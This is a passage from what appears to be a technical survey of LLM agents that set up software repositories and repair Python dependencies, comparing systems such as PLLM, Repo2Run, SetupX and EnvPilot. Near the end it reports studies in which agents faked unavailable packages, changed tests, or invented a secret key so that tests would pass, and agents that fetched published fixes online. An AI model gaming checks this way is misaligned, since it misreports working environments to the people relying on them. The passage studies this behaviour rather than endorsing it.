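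The log's contribution to this gain is hard to isolate because every repair is also another attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10.5% chance of success, three attempts without any log would succeed 28.3% of the time, almost exactly the published figure. Real attempts on the same repository aren't independent, and 19 of the 40 repositories never worked in ten runs. Allowing for those 19 lowers the estimate to about 26%, and differences among the other 21 would lower it further. The log probably helped, but measuring by how much would require a comparison with three fresh attempts.

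Better documentation seems to have mattered less than repair. When Milliken and colleagues gave the model every relevant document in advance, the average success rate was 34.7% instead of 28.8%. But this test excluded repositories with no relevant documents, and the agent had only ever set up one of those, so excluding them raises the average even if the documents make no difference.

Some repairs were easy. The model used the log to find and correct a typo it had made in a Dockerfile for beets, a program for organising music collections. NoneBot2, a chatbot framework, was harder because its tests need packages that Poetry installs only with the `--all-extras` option, which the relevant documentation doesn't mention. An import error can show which module is missing, but not which option would install it, and the agent never set up NoneBot2.

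### A 9-billion-parameter model with index data and build errors

The most detailed evidence on what a compact model can do with an error message comes from PLLM, a system that repairs Python dependencies with the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. In *The Last Dependency Crusade* (originally *Raiders of the Lost Dependency*), Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) tested it on 2,891 single Python files from GitHub's Gist service, not on whole repositories. Each file still failed with an import error after a simple attempt to install what it imports.

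PLLM works in a loop:

1. The model reads the file and names the packages and the Python version it needs. A text search adds any imports that the model missed.
2. For each package, the model chooses from a list of PyPI releases that suit that Python version.
3. PLLM builds a container and runs the program. It does this in parallel for the chosen Python version and the versions next to it.
4. If the program fails, PLLM sorts the error into one of eight types and asks the model a question written for that type, such as which module is missing.
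5. The model's answer changes the packages or their versions, and PLLM builds again, up to ten times.

A repair counts as successful if the program runs without import, attribute or syntax errors. PLLM repaired about 1,440 programs (50%) in a single run over the whole collection, and 1,583 (54.8%) in ten runs combined. ReadPyE, the best earlier tool in the comparison, repaired 1,365 using a database of known packages and no language model. It was faster, averaging 63 seconds per successful repair compared with 151 for PLLM.

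Repeated builds helped PLLM set up a program that needed two packages, rx and twisted. PLLM and PyEGo, another database tool, both identified the packages correctly, but PyEGo chose a version of rx that failed when the program ran. PLLM found a working version after a few rounds. Repeated builds don't help when the model misidentifies what is missing. For a program that needed only pymongo, a package for connecting to a database, PLLM also tried to install pip and bson. The setup failed, probably because the bson package on PyPI clashes with the module of the same name that pymongo provides.

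Bartlett and colleagues also tested the models without the PyPI data, but not without error feedback. On a sample of 422 programs, Gemma 2 9B repaired an average of 171 without the PyPI data and 203 with it. Llama 3.1 8B gained more, going from 111 to 197. Gemma 2 27B did slightly better without the data, while Gemma 2 2B repaired only 86 programs with it.

The closest comparison with and without feedback is between PLLM's first build and its full run. *Breaking the Dependency Chaos* (Chowdhury, Banik and Shamim, 2026) reports a success rate of about 8% on the first build and about 50% after a full run. A compact model can therefore gain a great deal from repeated builds. However, PLLM averaged about 24 builds per program, and its prompt instructs the model to spread its choices across the available versions. Some of the gain would probably have come from trying many versions and keeping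 the one that worked, even if the model had never seen an error message.

### How much of the message reaches the model

PLLM doesn't use all the information that pip provides. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues, the web framework Flask 2.0 needs version 2.0 or later of the Werkzeug package. If PLLM has chosen Werkzeug 0.16, pip reports the requirement, but PLLM leaves it out of the next prompt and asks the model for another version. PLLM also changes one package at a time, so it can't fix a conflict that requires several packages to change together.

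SMT-LLM uses the same 9-billion-parameter model as PLLM but relies on it for much less of the work. A program turns each error from pip into a formal constraint, such as "Werkzeug must be at least 2.0", and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for a set of versions satisfying every constraint. The model mainly fills in dependencies that PyPI doesn't record. SMT-LLM repaired 83.6% of the same 2,891 programs, averaging 4.9 builds and 2.3 calls to the model, compared with about 24 builds and 25 calls for PLLM.

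Better use of errors only partly explains SMT-LLM's results. It also made better first guesses, and 42.5% of its first builds succeeded. Later builds added another 41 percentage points, roughly as much as PLLM gained after its first build, but with about a fifth as many builds. This suggests that using error messages precisely mostly reduces the number of builds needed. The later builds also included other changes, such as trying a different Python version, so the effect of the constraints alone is uncertain.

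*MEMRES* (Tran, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reached 86.6% with the same model by calling it only when fixed rules and stored solutions had failed. Of the programs it repaired, 68% needed no call to the model. The paper also found that a third of PLLM's failures were syntax errors. In a sample of 100 of these, 91 came from running Python 2 programs under Python 3. The error message makes this easy to recognise, but PLLM can't act on the message because it keeps the Python version fixed once a build has started.

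These studies suggest that an ordinary program can handle many common error messages better than a 9-billion-parameter model. This result may not fully apply to repositories. The Gist programs date from 2011 to 2019 and often need the same well-known packages, so a table of known fixes covers many of them. A repository has configuration files that already specify some of what it needs, but it also has many more imports and its own build process.

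*Escaping Python Dependency Hell* (Poweska, Oyanguren and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for the model. Its system repaired 1,500 of the programs, 1,495 of them by replaying stored solutions. A repair loop, in which Gemma 2 saw classified build errors and had up to five rounds, repaired only the other five. The stored solutions came from earlier tools, including PLLM, so the programs left for the model were mostly those that these tools had failed to repair. The five successes are therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on a typical program.

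Poweska and colleagues also score PLLM lower than the original study does, at 1,169 programs. Their list of PLLM's failures includes 228 results labelled "OtherPass" or "DjangoPass". If those count as successes, the total is 1,397, close to the roughly 1,440 that Bartlett and colleagues report for one run. Much of the difference may therefore come from how the two studies count successes.

### Small models that repeat the failed command

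An error message can also make a very small model more likely to repeat its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined five models with 0.14 to 1.24 billion parameters. In 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the feedback raised the probability of the action that had just failed relative to that of a correct action. For four of the five models, the correct action also became more likely, but the failed action's probability increased more.

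The models appear to repeat failed commands because language models tend to copy text already in the prompt, including the failed command. Rewording the error message had little effect, while removing the literal text of the failed command had a much larger one. A scaffold could therefore describe what failed without including the command. These models are much smaller than Qwen3-8B, and larger models may be less prone to copying. But Eliseeva and colleagues also saw the Bash Agent repeat failing commands with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so larger models can have the problem too.

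Studies of related tasks mostly find that small models gain something from feedback. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, includes the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Across all its models, feedback raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by an average of 5 percentage points. Almost all of this gain came from fewer compilation failures, while runtime failures and logical errors barely changed. Similarly, in EnvBench, feedback helped most with errors that a tool reported directly. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 gained more than its versions specialised for programming, perhaps because the specialised versions made fewer simple mistakes to begin with.

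*Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (2025) tests whether models can repair software packages that stop building when moved to a different type of processor. Success rose over three rounds of build logs, but the gains varied by model, and a smaller model completed only a few repairs. The test without feedback also took away the models' tools, so the difference in results isn't due to logs alone. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), which covers the same kind of repair, also found that some models gained much more than others from another round.

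Even a strong model benefits from only a limited number of repair rounds. In *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (2025), GPT-5 wrote installation recipes for scientific software on supercomputers and made most of its successful fixes in the first few rounds. When the researchers allowed 30 rounds, two packages alternated between two errors because each fix brought back the other. The researchers recommend stopping after 5 to 15 rounds. Adding the results of an automatic audit of the recipe made the error signals clearer, which helped the weaker models most.

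### The cost in tokens, time and memory

Interaction used about five to nine times as many tokens in EnvBench. The figures below are averages per repository.

| Language and backbone | No-feedback script | Bash Agent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, GPT-4o | 11,000 | 59,000 | 5.4 times |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 10,800 | 97,000 | 9.0 times |
| Java and Kotlin, GPT-4o | 15,600 | 77,000 | 4.9 times |
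| Java and Kotlin, GPT-4o-mini | 15,500 | 135,000 | 8.7 times |

GPT-4o-mini needed more tokens than GPT-4o, both for Python repositories and for Java and Kotlin ones. Java and Kotlin repositories required more tokens than Python ones, mainly because their build tools print longer logs. At OpenAI's prices in February 2025, the Bash Agent with GPT-4o cost $0.15 per Python repository and $0.20 per Java or Kotlin repository. Compared with no-feedback scripts, each additional success cost about $9.35 in Python and $0.76 in Java and Kotlin.

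For Python, using the same number of tokens on repeated attempts without feedback might set up more repositories. Five no-feedback scripts by GPT-4o use about 55,000 tokens, slightly less than one session of the Bash Agent. Kovrigin and colleagues found that five such attempts set up 29 of the 329 repositories, while the Bash Agent set up 22 in one session. The figures come from two studies, so the comparison is only rough. With GPT-4o-mini, however, five attempts set up 15 repositories, compared with 18 for the Bash Agent.

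Longer tasks use more tokens. On AES-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that a simple bash agent with GPT-4o-mini used about 380,000 tokens per repository and set up 23 of the 112. SWE-agent used 192,000 tokens per repository and RepoLaunch used 387,000. Installamatic attempts averaged more than eight minutes, and the longest took almost 80, mostly because of repeated builds, which a faster model wouldn't shorten much.

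On a laptop, the limit is more likely to be memory than price. The token totals above are much larger than any single prompt because they count the conversation again each time the scaffold sends it to the model, but the prompt still grows with every command. At roughly four characters per token, an output of 5,000 characters takes about 1,250 tokens, and 30 such outputs take 37,500. Qwen3-8B handles 32,768 tokens without special settings, so command output alone could exceed its limit in a full session. A typical 8-billion-parameter model would also need about 5.5 gigabytes of working memory for 37,500 tokens.

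Cutting the middle out of long outputs shortens the prompt but can remove the useful part. Pip prints a version conflict at the end, so truncation usually keeps it. In a long compilation, the first real error may be in the middle, followed by hundreds of lines that result from it. PLLM avoids this problem by extracting one error and sending the model one question about it. Bartlett and colleagues adopted this approach after finding that several errors in the same prompt often confused the model.

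## Agents that can undo steps and reuse past fixes

Even a failed command can change the machine an agent is working on. When an installation fails, pip doesn't remove any dependencies it has already installed. Hu and colleagues give the example of CuPy, a library for numerical computing on graphics cards. Without a working copy of Nvidia's CUDA software, `pip install cupy` fails but leaves two packages behind, fastrlock and numpy. They list 30 packages that behave this way, one of which leaves 58 others behind.

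Leftovers from failed commands can make a setup impossible to reproduce. For example, the project's tests may need numpy, which is present only because of the failed CuPy installation. Docker stops at the first error, so a Dockerfile that repeats the failed command won't build. If the command is left out, the resulting environment won't have numpy.

A command that succeeds can do harm that is harder to trace. For example, an agent installs a statistics package that works only with numpy 1, then uses a separate command to install a plotting package that requires numpy 2. Pip replaces numpy, prints a warning and returns zero. The statistics package fails when the tests load it, perhaps several commands later, and by then the agent may have changed other things.

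### How Repo2Run sets up a repository

Repo2Run, the agent by Hu and colleagues, deals with failed commands by restoring the container to its earlier state:

1. It starts a container with Python 3.10.
2. Before each command, it saves a snapshot of the container. It skips this for commands such as `ls` and `cat`, which normally only read files.
3. If the command returns a non-zero exit code, Repo2Run restores the snapshot. The model still sees the error message, with the middle cut out if it is long.
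4. The model puts the packages it wants on a waiting list. If the list contains conflicting version constraints for the same package, the model has to settle them before the installation starts.
5. The model runs pytest. If the tests can't run, it reads the log and keeps working. It may correct the project's code, but it can't change or delete the original test files.
6. Once the tests run, an ordinary program turns the recorded commands into a Dockerfile.

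The model can also switch to another version of Python, which discards everything installed so far. In one repository, the tests couldn't import StrEnum, which Python added in version 3.11, so the model started again with 3.11. The model switched versions in 48 of the 361 successful setups.

The program that writes the Dockerfile leaves out failed commands, which is safe because restoring the snapshot has already removed their effects. It also makes changes that a model could easily omit. For example, each command in a Dockerfile runs in a new shell, so the program adds the folder where the command originally ran and makes temporary environment variables permanent. It also replaces version ranges with the exact versions installed, so later builds don't install newer releases.

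### Which parts of Repo2Run matter

Hu and colleagues tested Repo2Run on 420 Python repositories, using GPT-4o as its language model. They compared it with GPT-4o writing a Dockerfile from the README, with SWE-agent, and with pipreqs, a tool that lists packages from a project's import statements without a language model. They also measured the effect of removing parts of Repo2Run.

| Approach | Dockerfile builds | Tests can run |
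|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | 420 (100%) | 361 (86.0%) |
| Repo2Run without restoring snapshots | 407 (96.9%) | 351 (83.6%) |
| Repo2Run with only shell commands | 388 (92.4%) | 175 (41.7%) |
| Repo2Run with the model writing the Dockerfile | 82 (19.5%) | 58 (13.8%) |
| GPT-4o with the README | 200 (47.6%) | 93 (22.1%) |
| SWE-agent | 113 (26.9%) | 38 (9.0%) |
| pipreqs | 125 (29.8%) | 25 (6.0%) |

Restoring snapshots made surprisingly little difference. Repo2Run set up 10 fewer repositories without it, and some of that gap may be chance because Hu and colleagues ran each version only once. Failed commands do cause damage, but on this benchmark the damage seldom determined whether setup succeeded.

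Writing the Dockerfile with an ordinary program mattered most. When GPT-4o had to write it from the record of its own session, only 58 repositories worked, fewer than when it wrote one from the README alone. SWE-agent, which scored 9.0%, also had to write its own Dockerfile, so much of Repo2Run's lead over it may come from this step, and less from being better at installing software.

The version with only shell commands lacked the snapshots, the waiting list, the test tool and the option to change Python versions. Together they account for about 44 percentage points, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

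Hu and colleagues also ran the full test suites of 50 repositories from the benchmark. At least half of the tests passed in 31 of Repo2Run's environments, including 17 where all of them passed. The corresponding figures for SWE-agent were 12 and 5. Repo2Run's lead is smaller by this measure, probably because some tests can pass even when other test files fail to load. Some failures will come from the projects' own bugs.

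Size made setup harder. Of 59 popular repositories with more than 10,000 lines of code, Repo2Run set up 30.

Hu and colleagues asked eight developers to each set up four repositories that the Repo2Run agent had set up successfully and two on which it had failed. The developers failed on 5 of the 32 attempts where Repo2Run had succeeded and on all 16 where it had failed. They took about 21 minutes per repository, compared with 29 for Repo2Run's successful setups. They were allowed to give up when they lost patience, so their failures don't prove that a setup was impossible.

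### Going back several steps

Repo2Run restores a snapshot only when a command returns an error, so it wouldn't undo the numpy replacement described above. SetupX, the agent by Zhou and colleagues, can undo it because it keeps a stack of snapshots and lets the model return to any earlier one. If the tests fail because of numpy, the model can go back to before it installed the plotting package and try another version.

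SetupX adds a snapshot to the stack when it tries a fix from its store of past solutions. If the fix fails, SetupX restores that snapshot automatically. The model decides whether to go further back, so it has to recognise when an earlier step caused the current problem. Zhou and colleagues don't describe snapshots before ordinary shell commands, so going back may also undo useful work.

HerAgent, by Li and colleagues, groups commands into blocks. The agent checks each block and tries to repair it if it finds a problem. If the repair fails, the agent can return to an earlier block, repair that one and rerun the later commands. Repairs to earlier blocks count towards the same limit as repairs to the current one, so the agent can't keep going back indefinitely.

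None of these methods makes trial and error completely safe. A Docker snapshot saves files but not running programs, so after restoring one, an agent would have to restart any database server that the tests need. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo changes made outside the container.

### Fixes retrieved by error message

Many projects have the same setup problems, but an agent without a memory has to solve them again each time. SetupX stores 600 past fixes, which a language model extracted from records of earlier setup attempts. Each entry contains the error messages and conditions that identify a problem, advice in plain English, commands to try, and a count of how often the fix has worked.

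One entry covers conflicts in Poetry's lock file and advises against switching to pip, the mistake Repo2Run made with FHEMPY. SetupX had retrieved this entry 63 times and recorded 37 successes and 15 failures. In the other 11 cases, it was unclear whether the advice had helped.

To find a fix, SetupX summarises the current problem and compares the summary and the error message with its stored entries. It converts each text to a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. The score of an entry is

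similarity × (1 + success rate) × weight

The weight is 1.5 for entries retrieved at least five times with a success rate of 20% or more, 0.6 for those retrieved as often with a success rate below 10%, and 1 for all others. The Poetry entry has a success rate of 59%, so its score is about 2.4 times its similarity. With a similarity of 0.4, it would outrank an untried entry with 0.9. An often-used fix can therefore rank highly for a problem it doesn't fit. To guard against this, SetupX has a language model read the ten highest-ranked entries and choose up to three.

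SetupX delays updating its success counts because a fix may look good at first and cause trouble later. The next time it needs a fix, it reviews up to five steps that followed the previous one and records whether that fix helped. This catches some delayed damage, but not a conflict that appears ten steps later.

Before SetupX can finish, a separate verification agent has to run the project's tests and approve the result. The verifier may not install packages or change the project, so it can't hide a problem by repairing it. For the TerminusDB client, SetupX started the database server that the client needs and ran 122 integration tests successfully. Qwen Code also started the server but only collected the tests without running them.

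### How much the stored fixes add

SetupX, with qwen3.5-plus as the backbone, passed the audit by Zhou and colleagues on 92 of 100 Python repositories from EnvBench. It passed on 82 without stored fixes, and Claude Code passed on 73 with the same backbone. On the 19 hardest repositories, SetupX passed on 15 and Claude Code on 12.

The stored fixes didn't help with every repository. SetupX set up trax and neuralforecast, two machine learning libraries, only when it had no stored fixes. Since it still set up ten more repositories overall with stored fixes, it must have gained at least twelve others. Zhou and colleagues ran each version once, so some of these gains and losses may be due to chance.

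How SetupX selects past fixes also matters. When it used the three highest-scoring entries instead of letting a language model choose, it passed on 86 repositories. Zhou and colleagues then added 1,770 misleading entries, such as real fixes paired with the wrong error messages. SetupX still passed on 88 repositories when the language model chose, but on only 81 when it relied on the scores, which is no better than using no past fixes.

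These experiments don't measure the value of going back several steps. SetupX takes its snapshots when it tries a stored fix, so the version without fixes may have had no snapshots to return to. If so, the ten-point gain combines the effects of stored fixes and undoing steps. The stored fixes also come from EnvBench. Zhou and colleagues removed the fixes that came from the 100 test repositories, but the rest may still work better on this benchmark than on unrelated projects.

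### EnvPilot and its 667 stored solutions

EnvPilot, by Chen and colleagues, is a cleaner test of stored fixes because it adds them to an existing agent, a version of SWE-agent adapted for environment setup. Chen and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to turn 781 records of setup attempts into 667 entries, each with a problem, an explanation of the solution and an action. They checked a random sample of 34 entries by hand. None of the 667 entries comes from a repository in their benchmark, AES-Bench.

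One entry describes a Rust build that fails because the library `libgcc_s.so.1` is missing. The explanation is that the Rust tools need the libgcc package, and the action is `apk add libgcc`. This command works on Alpine Linux but not on Ubuntu, which AES-Bench uses, so the agent has to understand the explanation and find the Ubuntu equivalent.

EnvPilot looks for useful entries before anything goes wrong. It first summarises the project's languages, tools and test commands from its files. A language model then writes questions about problems that might occur, such as how to make an old version of PyTorch work with Python 3.9. EnvPilot searches the stored problems for each question and scores each entry by adding up 1/(rank + 60) across the questions. An entry that ranks first for one question scores 0.016, while one that ranks tenth for three questions scores 0.043. This favours fixes that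 address several likely problems. The ten highest-scoring entries go into the agent's prompt.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the backbone, EnvPilot set up 84, 78 and 87 of the 112 projects in three runs. Chen and colleagues report the median, 84 projects or 75.0%, as their main result. Without stored fixes, the agent set up 72, 70 and 67. The worst run with fixes beat the best run without them, so the average gain of about 12 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. This gain is close to the ten points in SetupX.

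The evidence for the details of the design is weaker. Chen and colleagues tried four simpler versions of the memory:

- searching with the project's README instead of questions
- storing plain descriptions instead of structured entries
- leaving out the actions
- leaving out the explanations

The simpler versions of EnvPilot each set up 75 projects, nine fewer than the full version. The researchers conclude that the agent needs the complete entries and the more careful search. But the full version's worst run set up 78 projects, so its lead of nine could largely be luck. With 5, 10, 15 and 20 entries, EnvPilot set up 77, 84, 83 and 80 projects respectively, and these differences are also too small to establish that ten is best.

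Stored fixes can also mislead an agent. For one version of pytest, `pip install` was enough, but EnvPilot sometimes ran unnecessary checks and cleanup that caused new problems. It set up 17 of 25 C and C++ projects with no memory entries, 15 with the default ten, and 20 with fifteen. These results vary too much to show that memory harms C and C++ projects, but they also give no evidence that it helps at the default setting.

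The agent used its memory successfully on the Nuxt project. With stored fixes, it installed Node.js with a version manager instead of apt, built the project's packages before testing them, and installed the browser files that the tests needed. The fixes supposedly included Nuxt's requirement for Node.js 20, even though no attempts at Nuxt went into the memory. EnvPilot may have found this requirement in the project's own files, in which case the example overstates the memory's contribution.

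### Does design matter more than the model?

Zhou and colleagues argue that the design of the agent and the quality of its stored fixes matter more than the strength of the backbone model. When they replaced qwen3.5-plus with Claude Opus 4.6, SetupX still passed on 92 repositories but cost more than ten times as much. Design makes a large difference even when the backbone is the same, since eight systems using qwen3.5-plus had pass rates between 38% and 92%.

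But the swap is a poor test of how much the model matters, because Qwen3.5-plus is also a large, strong model. A perfect score would have been only eight points higher, and some of the remaining repositories may be impossible to set up within the one-hour limit. With 100 repositories and one run each, a real difference of several points could easily go unnoticed. SetupX's verifier, which resembles the audit, may also bring both models up to the audit's standard. The swap would be more informative in a version of SetupX without the verifier or stored fixes.

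Chen and colleagues found evidence of the opposite. They tested SWE-agent and EnvPilot with a weaker and a stronger backbone on AES-Bench and on the 50 repositories from the ExecutionAgent study.

| Benchmark and backbone | SWE-agent | EnvPilot | Gain from stored fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-Bench, GPT-4o-mini | 24.1% | 46.4% | 22.3 points |
| AES-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 | 62.5% | 75.0% | 12.5 points |
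| ExecutionAgent's repositories, GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 46.0% | 18.0 points |
| ExecutionAgent's repositories, DeepSeek-V3 | 56.0% | 72.0% | 16.0 points |

On both benchmarks, switching to the stronger model helped more than adding stored fixes, and SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 did better than EnvPilot with GPT-4o-mini.

Repo2Run depends on the model in a similar way, though this was tested on very few projects. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it set up 14 of 23 Python projects across the two benchmarks with DeepSeek-V3 and 6 with GPT-4o-mini. Its snapshots and Dockerfile program worked the same way with both models, but the model had to find the right commands.

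Agent design and model strength therefore both matter, and their relative importance depends on how much the models differ in strength. Among strong models, a good design may make the choice of model almost irrelevant on an easy enough benchmark, but that doesn't justify replacing a strong model with a weak one.

### What this means for compact models

None of the Repo2Run, SetupX and EnvPilot studies reports testing a compact open-weight model. The claim that an agent's design matters more than its model is therefore untested for models that run on a laptop or a single graphics card, where good design would help most. GPT-4o-mini is the weakest model in these studies, but its size is unknown.

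Encouragingly, stored fixes nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's success rate on AES-Bench, perhaps because a weaker model knows fewer solutions itself. The system by Tran and colleagues, which repaired single Python files with a 9-billion-parameter model, also relied mostly on fixed rules and stored solutions. Setting up a whole repository requires more decisions, so this approach may not work as well there.

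Some parts of these designs should suit compact models because an ordinary program can handle them, such as restoring a snapshot after a failed command or writing a Dockerfile from a list of successful commands. Other parts could be harder. SetupX's model has to decide when to go back and how far, adapt stored commands to the current project, and reply in a fixed format. A compact model that can't identify the cause of an error may return to the wrong snapshot.

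Memory on the graphics card is another constraint. EnvPilot's stored fixes don't lengthen the prompt much. EnvPilot used about 7,900 tokens per call to DeepSeek-V3, compared with 6,500 for the same agent without the fixes. But it searches them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model as large as Qwen3-8B. Keeping both models in memory at 4 bits per parameter would take about 8 gigabytes, plus working memory. A smaller embedding model would save space but might retrieve less suitable fixes.

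A direct test would run Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B in SWE-agent on AES-Bench, with and without EnvPilot's stored fixes. Repeating each run several times would matter more than it did for DeepSeek-V3, because Qwen3-8B's results on EnvBench varied widely between runs.

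## What internet access is needed for

An agent setting up a repository can use a network connection to download packages, find out which versions of a package exist, and read documentation or reports of an error it has encountered. Package managers combine the first two uses. When a script runs `pip install pandas`, pip looks up the available versions without passing the list to the model that wrote the script. The script can omit version numbers as long as the newest compatible release is the right one, but for old repositories it often isn't.

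### What each benchmark allows

In Kovrigin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B writes a setup script without looking anything up, so it has to rely on its training for anything missing from the prompt. The evaluation program then runs the script in a container with internet access, which the script uses to download packages.

EnvBench's Bash Agent works in a terminal with internet access, so it can do all three. It can list a package's versions with `pip index versions` and fetch a web page with a command such as `curl`. But it has no search engine, and Eliseeva and colleagues don't mention it relying on web pages.

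Researchers who set up repositories in bulk to build benchmarks for coding agents have made other choices about internet access. RepoLaunch, one of the scaffolds in the model-size comparisons, comes from *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), and its agent can search the web and the project's issue tracker. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) introduced SetUpAgent, which reads web pages that the project refers to. The researchers used it to build SWA-Bench, which consists of applications, and SWEE-Bench, which covers a wider range of Python packages, but they switched off web browsing for SWEE-Bench. In *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), a model writes an installation recipe from the repository's files and corrects it using error logs.

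| Benchmark and approach | Downloading packages | Finding versions | Reading the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvBench, no-feedback script | When the finished script runs | No | No |
| EnvBench, Bash Agent | During setup | Yes | Possible from the terminal |
| Repo2Run, its own agent | During setup | Yes | Possible from the terminal |
| SWE-bench-Live, RepoLaunch | During setup, up to the commit date | Up to the commit date | Web search and issue tracker |
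| SWA-Bench, SetUpAgent | During trial installations, up to the issue date | Only through error messages | Pages the project refers to |
| SWEE-Bench, SetUpAgent | During trial installations, up to the issue date | Only through error messages | No |
| SWE-rebench, installation recipes | During trial installations, partly from local copies | Only through error messages | No |

One reason to block web access is that agents may find the answer online. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of agents that fix bugs, found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the project's published fix in 312 of 439 trials. Among the scored trials, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The researchers discarded all pass rates from runs with web access. In environment setup, the equivalent of the published fix is a working Dockerfile. EnvBench leaves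 out repositories that contain one, but an agent with web access might still find one elsewhere.

Blocking the web without blocking package downloads takes some work. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) left the network on so that its agents could install packages, but disabled the search tool and told the agents not to use the internet. None of the agents tried to install anything. A network filter is more reliable than these measures. The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) checks each connection against a policy, which can send package requests to an internal server and refuse other destinations. An agent behind such a filter could still install packages and list their versions but couldn't read bug reports.

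### What a machine needs without a connection

Without internet access, everything a setup would normally download has to be on the machine beforehand. This includes compilers, system libraries and the right version of the programming language. For example, pyenv has to download any version of Python that isn't installed.

`pip download` saves a package and its dependencies in a folder, from which pip can later install them offline. A prebuilt package that contains compiled code works only on a particular operating system and type of processor, and often only with one version of Python, so a folder filled on a Mac may be useless in a Linux container. To install a package from source code, pip needs build tools such as setuptools, which it normally downloads for each build. As a result, `pip install .` can fail offline even if all of the project's own dependencies are installed.

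*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports an experiment run in containers with no network access, where only the build tools that pip needs were preinstalled. Any installation that needed another package failed, so the researchers recorded whether the assistant tried to install the project rather than whether it succeeded.

Preparing a machine is easier while the network is still on. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) builds its containers with a connection and warns that the agent may later have to work without one. Its instructions call for downloading each language's packages in advance, such as with `cargo fetch` for Rust or `go mod download` for Go. They also set Go to use its installed version, because it may otherwise try to download another. Downloading in advance works here because somebody already knows what the task needs. For an unfamiliar repository, finding that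 out is most of the job, and copying everything on PyPI instead would take far more space than a laptop has.

Even benchmarks that allow internet access preinstall some software. EnvBench's Python container includes Python 3.8 to 3.13, Poetry, uv, pipenv and conda. Its Java and Kotlin container includes Java 11, Maven, Gradle, Node.js and the Android SDK, which the agents had struggled to install. Kovrigin and colleagues also used EnvBench's base environment for the Repo2Run repositories, so they measured both of their setup scores for compact models on a prepared machine with an internet connection. On a new laptop without compilers or older versions of Python, the same scripts would probably fail more often.

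DeployBench agents start with less set up for them, on a bare Linux virtual machine, and some of the research code they have to run is years old. ResearchEnvBench, a similar benchmark, uses containers with Nvidia graphics drivers already installed. Nobody has published DeployBench results for a compact open-weight model, so there is no direct evidence of how much compact models depend on a prepared machine.

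### When an agent can't get a package

An agent without internet access should often respond to a missing package by reporting that setup is impossible. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tests whether agents do this, using four small repositories that each need a package the agent can't obtain. One package is on a private server that requires a password, one is on a company's internal network, one is available only through the vendor's own channel, and one is on a server whose security certificate the machine doesn't trust. The repositories' tests can pass only if the agent writes a fake package or changes the tests.

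Most agents faked the package. Without a rule against it, SetupX with Qwen3.5-Plus did so in all 16 runs. When the prompt told the model not to fake the package and to report the problem instead, it still faked it in 15 of 24 runs. Putting the rule in the repository's documentation helped even less. Agents faked the package in 21 of 24 runs, partly because many never opened the file.

A clear way to give up seems more important than the rule alone. Matter built a simpler agent with a direct rule and a way to stop and report the problem, and found no cheating in 16 runs with Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. To get the same result, Repo2Run also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

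These findings would complicate any experiment run without network access. A fake package can satisfy a check for missing imports or let pytest collect the tests, so an offline agent could get a high score for environments that don't work. Matter's experiments block only one package at a time, and he names no compact open-weight models. But a compact model that can't find a real solution could also raise its score by faking one.

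SetupX behaved better when the missing material was available online. In each of three real projects, Matter removed a component that the tests needed, and SetupX restored all three components from public sources. In a fourth project, the tests needed a secret key that wasn't available anywhere, so SetupX invented a key and changed the test to match.

### How old repositories break without changing

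A repository that worked two years ago can fail today even if nobody has changed its code. If its instructions ask for pandas without a version number, pip installs whatever release is newest when the command runs. This is called package drift. A lock file prevents most of it, but many projects don't have one.

*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) measured drift by running the same code in two environments, the first with packages from the time of the code's last change and the second with packages from 31 July 2025. Of the repositories whose tests passed in the first environment, 36.8% had at least one failing test in the second.

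One example is a program that checks data files from genetic studies. It ran in its April 2023 environment, which had Python 3.10 and pandas 1.3.5. In the newer environment, with Python 3.12 and pandas 2.3.1, it failed because it added a row to a table with `append`, a method that pandas had since removed. Pandas had also removed two options that the program used to read files.

EnvBench's test and Repo2Run's would probably not detect this failure. Pandas is installed, so no import is missing, and the test files load normally because the program calls `append` only when a test runs.

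The 36.8% may overstate how often someone following the original instructions would run into drift. The older environment in the example includes version 19.1 of a package called packaging, which was almost four years old by then. This suggests that the project had pinned some package versions and the benchmark updated them anyway. Some failures also came from timeouts or faults inside other packages, and Fujii and colleagues later removed those failures. But the figure leaves out repositories that also failed in the older environment.

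A list of well-known problem packages would help only partly. Fujii and colleagues checked 100 of the repositories by hand and found that NumPy caused a relatively large number of errors, but the largest group was 35 libraries that caused one error each.

Drift also affects benchmark scores. EnvBench fixes the version of each repository but not the versions of the packages on PyPI, so a script that passed in 2025 may fail in 2027. This makes it harder to compare an older model's published score with a new score.

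### Limiting packages by date

The simplest protection against drift is to hide every package version released after a certain date. Fujii and colleagues used pypi-timemachine, a program that sits between pip and PyPI. When pip requests the list of pandas versions, the program forwards the request to PyPI and removes the newer versions from the response. Pip then chooses from the remaining versions as it would have on that date. RepoLaunch does the same with the date of the commit, and Zhang and colleagues write that this significantly improves its success rate.

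SetUpAgent applies the date limit through uv, which has an option for excluding newer releases. It works in three phases:

1. It takes the Python version from the project's configuration or, if that fails, has a language model work it out, taking the date into account. The model then extracts installation and test commands from the documentation, continuous integration files and linked web pages. SetUpAgent sets uv to ignore packages released after the date of the bug report it is working on.
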